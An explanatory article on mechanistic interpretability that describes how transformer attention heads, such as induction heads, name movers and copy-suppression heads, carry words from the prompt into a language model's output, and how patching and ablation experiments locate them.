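# Attention heads and other late-layer components that ground language model output in the prompt

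## How a transformer can take words from its prompt

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that alternate attention, which moves information between words, with feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately. A transformer can draw an answer from its parametric memory, the knowledge that training stored in its weights, or from the supplied context. The supplied context is any text in the prompt that the answer could come from, such as a document, a stated fact or a user's claim. Output is grounded when it causally depends on the supplied context, whether it repeats the words or uses their meaning.

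The prompt and the model's memory can give different answers, for example when a leaflet in the prompt says the Colosseum is in Paris. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Over the past several years, they have examined the insides of models to find the parts that carry the prompt's answer into the output. Much of this work points to attention heads, the units that make up the attention half of each layer, and often to heads in the middle and later layers. How reliable this finding is depends on what a head does and how researchers measure it.

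### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running version of this vector the residual stream. Every attention head and feed-forward block reads from the stream and adds its result back. Because components only add to the stream, a later one can erase an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. The final vector at any position is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the components added.

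Many of these experiments use GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Newer models have more parts to search. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks in models of two to four billion parameters.

To predict the next token, the model takes the final vector at the last position, rescales it (a step called normalisation) and compares it with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. These stored vectors form the unembedding matrix. Each comparison gives a token its score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged, and a token whose logit is *d* higher than another's is e^*d* times as probable.

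A feed-forward block processes each position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the search for grounding starts with them. If "Paris" appears in the third line of the prompt and the answer comes at the end, at least one head has to move information about "Paris" toward the final position. Feed-forward blocks may still matter a great deal, since they can transform what a head delivers or promote a competing answer that the model learned in training.

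### What one head reads and what it writes

An attention head does two separable jobs. The first, reading, determines how much it attends to each position. The head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position, and a key vector from the stream at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position receives. The attention weights are never negative and add up to 1.

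The writing job settles what the head adds to the stream. The head computes a value vector from each position, averages the values using the attention weights, and passes the average through an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that the value and output matrices act together as a single matrix, here *M*, which does not depend on where the head looks. With *xⱼ* for the stream at position *j* and *aⱼ* for the attention weight on it, the head adds

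head output = Σⱼ *aⱼ* *M* *xⱼ*

to the stream at the current position. Because the final vector is a sum, each head's share of any token's logit is also a term in a sum. For a token *t*,

direct contribution to the logit of *t* = (1/σ) Σⱼ *aⱼ* (*uₜ* · *M* *xⱼ*)

where *uₜ* is the unembedding vector of *t* (with the normalisation's learned weights folded in) and σ is the scale factor of the final normalisation, held at the value it took in that run. The dot product measures how far the head's output points in the direction of *t*.

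Take the prompt "The leaflet puts the Colosseum in Paris. According to the leaflet, the Colosseum is in". Suppose that the rest of the network, with one head left out, gives "Rome" a logit of 11.0 and "Paris" 9.5. Between those two tokens alone, "Paris" has a probability of 18%. The missing head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Paris" in the prompt and spreads 0.2 over other words. At full attention, the "Paris" position would add 3.0 to the "Paris" logit, and the other words would subtract 0.5 on average. The head has no effect on "Rome". Its direct contribution is

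0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 2.3

which lifts "Paris" to 11.8, past the remembered rival, and its probability against "Rome" to 69%. If a different instruction cut the head's attention on "Paris" to 0.4, the same arithmetic would give 0.9. "Paris" would stop at 10.4 and "Rome" would win, although the head's matrix *M* had not changed at all.

A head like this, which attends to a token in the prompt and raises that token's logit, is a copying head.

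### Induction heads

The simplest well-understood copying mechanism is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe its rule as follows: if token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, and A now appears again, predict B. Suppose an article introduces a person called Marek Dobos and later reaches the word "Marek" again. Two heads in different layers cooperate to produce "Dobos":

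1. At the position of the first "Dobos", a previous-token head attends one step back and adds a record to the stream there: the word before this one was "Marek".
2. At the second "Marek", the induction head, in a later layer, forms a query that matches this record. It therefore attends to "Dobos".
3. Its value and output matrices copy what it finds, and the logit of "Dobos" goes up.

A one-layer model cannot do this, because the second head uses information that the first head wrote in an earlier layer. It can still copy in a cruder way. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, 10 of 12 heads tended to raise the logit of whatever token they attended to, but they attended only to tokens that could plausibly come next, given the statistics of the training text. Induction heads don't need those statistics. Olsson and colleagues identify them on repeated sequences of random tokens,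 where parametric memory doesn't help. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and make that token more likely as the next output.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports experiments on 34 transformers tracked through training, including more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Induction heads formed in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, during which the models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. The link is causal in small models, but the evidence for large ones is mostly correlational, and it remains a hypothesis that induction heads account for most of their ability to learn from a prompt.

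A newer experiment supports the timing. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced each head's behaviour on a particular text with its average behaviour over a corpus. They tested three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with saved training checkpoints. The replacement did not hurt performance early in training, but began to do so around the onset of induction. Before that point, attention seems to have done little that was specific to the prompt.

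Strict induction needs a repeated token to trigger it. Questions about a document rarely provide one, so a head has to find the answer by its role or meaning. The name-mover heads in GPT-2 small and the retrieval heads that copy from long documents both do some version of this.

### Attending, writing and causing

It is easy to confuse the claims that a head attends to the source, that it writes the answer, and that the output depends on it.

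Whether a head attends to a word depends only on the weights *aⱼ*. A head can put 0.8 of its attention on "Paris" and have a matrix *M* that lowers the "Paris" logit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the correct name in a sentence and lower its logit. High attention can also mean little, since heads often put surplus attention on an uninformative position, typically the first token.

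Whether a head writes the answer depends on the whole product of its attention and what *M* delivers. A head that writes the answer raises the answer's logit. Removing the head may not lower that logit, however, because other components may already be writing the same answer or may start to when the head is gone.

A head causes an output if changing the head changes the output, even if the head doesn't write the answer itself. In the Marek Dobos example, the previous-token head adds nothing to the logit of "Dobos" at the position where the model predicts it, but the induction head has nothing to match without the information that the previous-token head records. A head may also affect the output for reasons other than grounding, such as keeping the sentence grammatical. To show grounding, an experiment has to change the supplied context and show that the effect on the output passes through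 the head.

### Tools that read and tools that intervene

The easiest evidence to obtain is the attention pattern, the table of weights *aⱼ* for one head on one prompt. It shows only how much the head attends to each token.

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, or to the output of a single component, as if the network ended there. For a single head with the scale factor held fixed, the result is the direct contribution computed above. The lens assumes that the unembedding can already decode a middle layer's contents into words, which may not be true. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a version with a learned translation for each layer did produce readable predictions. An uninterpretable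 result from the plain lens is therefore weak evidence that a layer contains nothing relevant.

Both of these tools leave the model unchanged, while ablation removes a component's contribution to measure how much worse the model performs without it. The result can depend on what replaces that contribution. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they substituted the head's average output over similar sentences. This removes the information that varies between sentences (which name the head is outputting) and keeps what is constant (that it is outputting a name). A third option, resample ablation, inserts the head's output from an unrelated text. Removing any large group of components also harms the model in general, so Li and Subramani compare each ablation with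 the removal of a random set of the same size and composition.

Activation patching is more targeted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. In the leaflet example, the first run uses the original prompt and saves every head's output. The second uses a prompt that differs in one word, say "Madrid" for "Paris". The third repeats the Madrid prompt but replaces one head's output with the saved one. If this raises "Paris" relative to "Madrid", that head's output carries the copied word. The usual measure is the difference between the two words' logits, but each logit also needs to be checked separately, because a patch that merely damages the model can increase the difference by lowering the logit for "Madrid".

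Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping "Paris" for "Madrid" can find the heads that carry the city, but it will probably miss a component that determines whether the leaflet overrides memory, because that choice is the same in both prompts. The result also depends on how one corrupts the prompt. When Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the key words produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping in similar words did.

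The direction of patching also affects what the experiment tests, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Inserting clean output into a spoiled run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while inserting spoiled output into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If two heads each copy "Paris" and either one is enough, spoiling one changes nothing, so the necessity test misses both. The sufficiency test misses both when the model needs the two heads together, because restoring only one changes nothing.

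Patching a head normally lets the change affect every later component. Path patching, introduced by Wang and colleagues, confines the change to chosen routes, such as from one head to the logits without passing through any other head. It can therefore distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that acts through a later head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops this into a general method for stating and testing claims about where in a model a behaviour arises. When Zhang and Nanda instead patched whole heads in GPT-2 small and scored the results by logit difference, they detected only one of the three name-mover heads that Wang and colleagues had found with path patching.

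Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that even careful patching of one component at a time generally cannot establish whether a head's effect on the logit difference would stay the same if an earlier head also changed. The experiment has to change both. When they did this for one pair of connected heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, as long as the later head's output stayed fixed. The single-head measurement therefore carried over in that case, though they treat the result as exploratory, and it covers one well-studied circuit.

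### Compensation after an ablation

A head can write the answer and still seem dispensable. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads of GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that did not normally write the answer did so instead.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. When they removed whole attention layers while the model completed factual prompts, a later attention layer increased its own contribution, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, reduced it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the pattern came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without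 it.

The size of the effect is easy to compute for a single head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Across ordinary text and several model families, they found that repair is common in later layers but usually incomplete. It also varies widely from token to token and sometimes exceeds the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30% of the repair happens without a backup component, because removing a head tends to shrink the final vector. The normalisation step then divides by a smaller number, which increases the effect of the remaining components on the logit.

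In the leaflet example, the head put "Paris" ahead by adding 2.3 to its logit. If the rest of the network made up 70% of that after the head was ablated, "Paris" would still reach 11.1 against 11.0 for "Rome", and the printed answer would not change. An experimenter who recorded only the answer would conclude that the head did nothing. Measuring the logit would reveal a drop of about 0.7, which is why most of this research reports logits. Even so, a small ablation effect is poor evidence that a head did nothing in the intact model.

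### Why the method affects which layers look important

McGrath and colleagues define exactly what these tools measure. A component's total effect is the change in the output when one replaces its activity and lets everything after it react. Ablation and ordinary patching measure this effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when one replaces the component's activity but holds all other components at their original values. The logit lens, applied to one component, approximates the direct effect. Indirect effects travel through later components.

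In their Chinchilla model, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The effects of very late layers were almost entirely direct, since few layers come after them. Much of this follows from the architecture. Only components at the last position can add directly to the logits there. A head's output at an earlier position can affect those logits only if another head moves the information forward, so the previous-token head's direct effect on "Dobos" is exactly zero. Early layers also tend to produce intermediate results that later layers then convert into a choice of word.

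Ranking heads by direct effect will thus favour late layers on almost any task. The ranking can identify the heads that write the answer into the output, but the method nearly guarantees that these heads will be late, so their position does not show that the model locates or selects the supplied information late. Total-effect methods can detect the earlier steps, but they may also give an early component a high score for reasons unrelated to grounding. The first feed-forward block of GPT-2, for example, strongly affects the output on any task.

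To compare layers across models of different sizes, researchers use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 9 has a relative depth of 0.75 in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and 0.28 in the Chinchilla model, which has 32. Relative depth doesn't correct for differences between methods, which can be large even when the methods are similar. Li and Subramani tested the same models and tasks with two automated techniques for estimating how much each component matters. Both techniques selected components mostly from later layers, but one selected noticeably more from early layers. The sets they selected for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical.

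## Name-mover heads in GPT-2 and their reuse in a second task

Induction heads copy a word because the same sequence occurred earlier in the text, whereas the name-mover heads of GPT-2 small copy a word because of its role in the sentence. Wang and colleagues discovered name-mover heads while tracing how the model performs one task, indirect object identification, from input to output. The model must supply the next word of a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The experimenters drew the names at random, so a model that is consistently right must be using the prompt rather than parametric memory.

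GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

### One sentence from start to finish

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits with path patching, taking the replacement outputs from matching sentences that contained three unrelated names. They first found the heads that directly affected the answer, then the earlier heads that influenced those, and so on. The result was a circuit, meaning a set of components that together carry out a task, of 26 heads. A label such as 9.6 stands for head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero. In forward order, the circuit processes the sentence about Mary and John like this:

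1. At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Two induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", and detect the repetition that way. Both pairs add a record to the stream that this name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" (S stands for the subject of the sentence). They bring the record to the final position, where it changes the queries of later heads so that they match "John" less well.
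3. Also at "to", the name-mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend to the names in the sentence. With "John" suppressed, they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and their output raises her logit.

The duplicate-token and induction heads mostly pass the S-inhibition heads the position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that repeated a different name in the same position, and the logit difference barely changed. When they altered the position information, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. GPT-2 small therefore passes along something like a pointer to the position that the name movers should avoid.

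One head can both attend to a name and copy it, but the task takes more heads because others must first identify the correct name. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that the single head in a toy model copied names well but attended about equally to both candidates, giving each a probability of about one half.

This account also predicts that the model will fail if "Mary" occurs twice as well, because the procedure then has no unrepeated name to output. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. But the model still chose correctly in most cases where both names were repeated, so it cannot be following the three steps literally. According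 to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), GPT-2 small reuses every component of the original circuit on prompts like these, with extra connections from the additional name.

The 26 heads in the circuit still produced 87% of the normal logit difference when every other attention head was set to its average output. The circuit did worse on a harder test, in which Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. They found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, so the model must be using components that the circuit leaves out. All of these tests also left the feed-forward blocks in place, and the model could no longer do the task when every feed-forward block after the first layer was removed.

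### The copy test

The name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, but this might happen only in the test sentences. To check whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues tested what each head writes separately from where it attends. They took the residual stream at a name, just after the first feed-forward block, and multiplied it by the head's combined value and output matrix, *M*. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. They then converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens in the vocabulary.

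For each of the three name movers, the input name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in more than 95% of 1,000 trials, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The test bypasses the attention pattern, so it shows that a name mover would copy "John" as readily as "Mary" if it attended to "John". The S-inhibition heads and the heads before them determine which name is copied. The name movers are at relative depths of 0.75 to 0.83, so the copying happens late in GPT-2 small, but the computation that selects the name begins several layers earlier.

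### Late heads that push against copying

Two other late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower that name's logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. With the sign of their output reversed, these heads passed the copy test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. It is strange that training produces heads that reliably lower the right answer's logit, and the initial guess was that they hedge to limit the penalty when the model is confidently wrong.

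McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". They describe three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that is already in the prompt, here "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. It lowers the word's logit, which can let a better continuation win.

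They tested the two halves of the head separately. On the writing side, for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token put it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. On the reading side, they built a query from the model's prediction of a given token and compared it with keys for every token. The predicted token's own key was the best match in 95.7% of cases. When they deleted everything the head does except these two operations, what remained accounted for 76.9% of its effect on the model's output.

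So head 10.7 probably has no special role in sentences about Mary and John. The name movers promote a word from the prompt, and head 10.7 responds as it would to any copied word. It lowers the score for "Mary", but not by enough to change the model's top choice. The head lowers correct copies as well as mistaken repetitions. This matters for grounding because a correct answer taken from a document is also a copied word.

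Why training produces such heads is still uncertain. McDougall and colleagues found that removing head 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This fits the hedging idea, but they note that the better calibration may be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

### What the backup heads do

Wang and colleagues identified eight of the backup heads that make up for the loss of the name movers, and found that they do not all behave the same way in the intact model. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one prefers the first "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses.

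The negative heads also account for part of the recovery. Without the name movers, nothing has strongly promoted "Mary", so heads 10.7 and 11.10 have less to suppress and subtract less from its logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery in this task to these two heads. The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. When the name movers are absent, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it. McDougall and colleagues could explain only part of this behaviour from the name's direction in the residual stream, so other information must also help control the backup heads.

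### A second task: naming the colour of an object

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for the circuit that completes sentences about two people in a task with a different grammar and subject matter, to see whether the model uses it for anything else. The prompt in their Colored Objects task gives one worked example with other objects, then lists three items on a table, say a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

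GPT-2 Small performed too poorly on the colour task, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each. They first repeated the name experiment on the larger model and found the same kinds of heads. On the colour task, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

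Path patching again identified the heads that write the answer. Head 15.14 supplied 28% of the logit difference and head 16.15 another 13%. Both also do the final copying in the name task, as do 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15, although the importance of these three varies (18.5 matters much more for names). Merullo and colleagues then compared the most important 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads that belonged to at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) belonged to both.

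The main difference is in how the model directs the copying heads:

| Stage | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads find the repeated name | Largely the same heads find the object in the question |
| Direct the copying heads | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 steer them away from the repeated name | Content-gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 steer them toward the colour of that object |
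| Copy the answer | Mover heads, including 15.14 and 16.15 | Largely the same heads |
| Lower a competing answer | Head 19.1 lowers the repeated name | Head 19.1 is mostly inactive |

The content gatherers attend from the end of the prompt to the question, mainly to the object and the word "color". When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, which is close to guessing. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

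The label "negative" also fits head 19.1 only partly. It lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, like its counterparts in GPT-2 small, but in the name task it attends to the repeated name, so it helps the model. It was the most important single head for that task in GPT-2 Medium.

The 78% figure depends on the 2% cutoff, and Merullo and colleagues say there is no settled way to measure overlap. They also compared other tasks, including one in which the model completes a date range with a later year and relies mainly on feed-forward blocks. Only 4 of the 18 components in that circuit also appeared in the colour circuit, and only 3 in the name circuit. Not every pair of tasks therefore overlaps as much as names and colours do, although Li and Subramani later found substantial overlap between unrelated tasks in newer models.

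Another comparison used prompts such as "The capital of France is", where the answer has to come from parametric memory. Four of the seven heads that helped output the capital were mover heads from the other two tasks. They attended to "France", where early feed-forward blocks had built up information about the country, and raised the logit of "Paris". The same head can thus copy a word from the prompt in one task and output a recalled fact in another, so an active mover head does not show that the answer is grounded in the prompt.

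### Making the colour task use the name task's pattern

Even when GPT-2 Medium got the colour task wrong, it had always narrowed the answer to three colours, so it mainly lacked a way to reject the two wrong ones. The inhibition heads reject the wrong name in the name task. They were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example.

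Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about which object the question concerns may not be ready by the time the inhibition heads run, since the content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

They therefore forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to divide their attention at the final position equally between the two wrong colours, and let the rest of the model run normally. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and no answer that had been right became wrong. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only head 19.1.

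The experimenters had to know the right answer to make this intervention, so it isn't a method for improving a model. Head 19.1 lowers the logit of anything it attends to, so the gain from it is also unsurprising. The inhibition heads provide better evidence because they work mostly through later heads. After the intervention, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled on average. This is what we would expect from the name circuit, but the sentences had no people in them. Inhibition and copying seem to form a unit that GPT-2 Medium can use on different material if the inhibition heads receive the right input.

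### When copying heads form during pretraining

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium are base models, so their copying heads formed without instruction tuning. To find out when such heads appear, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of pretraining. They extracted a new circuit at each saved checkpoint and scored its heads for known behaviours. In models of every size, name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training, as the model learned the name task or just before.

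Some heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the model's performance held steady. Layer 4 of that 12-layer model has a relative depth of 0.33, so name movers can occur outside the late layers. The circuit's overall procedure was more stable than its individual heads. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the circuit kept the same main steps across checkpoints, and its name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer.

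Copy suppression helps in these models because earlier components have promoted both names by the time the suppressing heads act, and these heads then make the name that occurs more often less likely. This raises the question of what a model does if it learns to copy before it learns to suppress.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found in *Copying Before Suppression* that Pythia models go through a phase of choosing the wrong name during training. After about 4 billion tokens, the 160-million-parameter model picked the right name in only 31.7% of sentences, below the 50% expected by chance. Its general ability to predict text was improving throughout this period. The same dip occurred in the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, and in all nine retrainings of the smallest of the three with a different random seed, data order or starting weights.

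To find the cause, they selected heads that seemed to promote the repeated name. On separate prompts, they replaced those heads' outputs with averages from sentences with no repeated name. The logit difference improved by 0.29 to 0.80 across all three sizes. They then changed only the name these heads read at its first mention, and the heads' support moved toward the substituted name. This is good evidence that the heads were copying a name, not just making the model generally worse.

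The head that would later suppress the repeated name was almost inactive at this stage. In the smallest model, this head (8.9) put less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention, but 85% a thousand training steps later, as the model recovered. Dahiya and Blondin also inserted the head's weights from the end of training into the early model. This raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85, 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same intervention raised it 68% and 41% of the way. One head's learned weights can therefore correct much of the error, though other components also have to develop.

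They found related reversals in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, two separately trained GPT-2 models and OLMo-1B, an open model from another laboratory. They did not establish that the same kinds of heads caused the reversals in these models, and the early effect in OLMo was very small (0.04 logits). They also do not know why copying comes first. Suppression may have nothing to act on until copying exists, as McDougall and colleagues' description of head 10.7 would suggest.

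A larger model shows a similar order on a harder task. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that define endings for made-up words, show some combinations and ask for a new one, so copying from the closest example gives a wrong answer. Early in the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B, the choice between the copied and the correct answer depended more on the closest example than on the question. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens, and in the same interval heads that favoured the correct answer overtook heads that favoured copying. Accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens. Silencing the copying heads was not enough to produce correct answers, so the model still had to learn to construct them.

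Some copying heads appear much later in training than the name movers. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counts retrieval heads, which copy from distant parts of long prompts, at 45 checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model. The model had about 100 of them for the first 2 trillion training tokens, and then the number rose roughly 3.5-fold. This is a single training run, and its data mixture or learning-rate schedule may have determined the timing.

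### What larger models have since shown

Research on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium is now mainly of historical importance. It gave later studies their vocabulary and most of their methods. The kinds of heads it described have remained more relevant than the specific circuit.

Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect in each task. Five heads appeared on both lists in GPT-2 Large, but none did in GPT-2 XL. Even so, four of the XL model's top heads from the name task also acted as movers on the colour task, and another acted as a negative mover. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks can use different heads for it.

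Opposing heads also appear in current small models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes "copiers" and "brakes" in Qwen, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on a labelling task. Removing the brakes increased the answer's lead. Circuits of 107 heads in SmolLM3 and 111 in Llama reproduced the behaviour on their own, about four times as many heads as Wang and colleagues needed for GPT-2 small.

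Name movers may not be the most important heads in every model. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran the name task on three models with about 1 billion active parameters each. Xu classified heads by where they attend, removed each type as a group (only the top five for name movers and S-inhibition heads), and compared the effect with that of removing random heads in the same layers. In OLMoE, removing the name movers cut accuracy by 18 percentage points, while removing random heads made almost no difference. In OLMo 1B, the S-inhibition heads mattered most, with a loss of 32 points. In Pythia 1B, removing the name movers raised accuracy by 7 points, and the largest loss, 82 points, came from removing heads that attend to the previous word.

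The Pythia result seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found name movers throughout that model family. The methods probably explain much of the difference. Tigges and colleagues measured heads' effects along particular paths, while Xu removed heads and let the model compensate. When Xu removed the name movers and S-inhibition heads of Pythia 1B together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The late heads do contribute, but the model can still do the task when only the name movers are removed. Xu also selected heads by attention, so some of them may attend to the right name without copying it.

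The largest challenge to calling these heads "late" comes from *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), in which Venkatesh removed heads one at a time from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In the Pythia models, the most important head for the name task was at a relative depth of 0.5 to 0.67, and eliminating 80% of the logit difference required removing two to five heads. In each Qwen2.5 model, removing one head was enough. That head was in the last layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model but in layer 0, the first layer, of the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models.

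Venkatesh attributes the concentration to grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share the same keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses it and Pythia does not, but the two families also differ in training data and other respects, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The layer-0 heads probably do not copy names. Removing all the attention heads in that layer reduced the larger Qwen2.5 models' accuracy on memorised facts by 97% and 93%, so the layer appears to do early processing that many tasks need.

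## Which layers of Qwen3-8B copy a name from the prompt

Removing a head, as Venkatesh did in Qwen2.5, can show that a model needs it, but can't show at which layer the answer moves from the prompt to the final position. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by controlling which layers could attend to a name and checking whether the model could still give it as the answer.

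The experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers of 32 heads each. The prompts are about 20 words long and follow five templates. One states that Orwell is the speaker's friend and then asks for the friend's name. The others put the name on a badge, in a visitor register, in a bare statement of fact, or in a list with an apple, a mouse and a flute. All 100 names are famous, and half are a single token, such as "Einstein". No prompt mentions a second person, so unlike GPT-2 small with Mary and John, the model never has to choose between two names.

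He and colleagues sorted the answers into five types: the exact name, the right person in different words ("Albert" for "Einstein"), a different person, no name at all, and ungrammatical text.

### Limiting which layers can attend to the name

The main experiment runs the model three times for each window of consecutive layers, such as layers 16 to 23. If the name is "Einstein", a control prompt has an unrelated name, such as "Messi", in the same place.

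1. The model processes the Einstein prompt up to the start of the window, and the experimenters save the vector at the name's position.
2. The model processes the control prompt. At the start of the window, the experimenters replace the vector for "Messi" with the saved one, so that the final position can attend to "Einstein" inside the window. At the end of the window, they save the vector at the final position.
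3. The model processes the control prompt again from the beginning. At the end of the window, the experimenters insert the saved final-position vector, and the model continues and writes an answer.

If the answer is "Einstein", the final position must have received the name inside the window. Other words in the prompt could also pick up the name and pass it on, so He and colleagues blocked those words from attending to the name's position in every run. In the main version, they also blocked the final position from attending there outside the window, where it would have received "Messi".

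They blocked a path by setting its attention weight to zero after the softmax, the step that makes a head's weights add up to 1. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, had traced memorised facts by blocking attention before this step, which raises the remaining weights so that they still add up to 1. In the leaflet example, a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Paris" and 0.2 on other words. Blocking "Paris" before the softmax would raise the other words' share to 1, and they would then subtract 0.5 from the "Paris" logit instead of 0.1. Blocking it afterwards leaves their effect at 0.1, so the experiment measures only the loss of "Paris". However, the head's total attention is then 0.2, which never happens in normal operation and could disturb later layers.

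### Two groups of layers in the second half

He and colleagues tried windows of 8, 10 and 12 layers. They also ran the reverse test, in which the model worked normally except that one window of 8 layers could not attend to the name. The two tests agree closely:

| Region | Only this region can attend to the name | This region cannot attend to the name |
|---|---|---|
| First half | No names recovered | Few or no failures |
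| Around layer 20 | Success peaks with 8-layer windows | Many failures |
| Around layer 24 | Success falls sharply with 8- and 10-layer windows | Almost no failures in four of the five templates |
| Last layers | Success rises again | Many failures |

The group of layers at the end of the network can copy a name without the group near layer 20. Windows of 12 layers did best near the end, and the last 12 layers start at layer 24, counting from zero. The boundaries are approximate because even the smallest window covers more than a fifth of the network and contains 256 heads. The experiment doesn't identify which of those heads do the copying.

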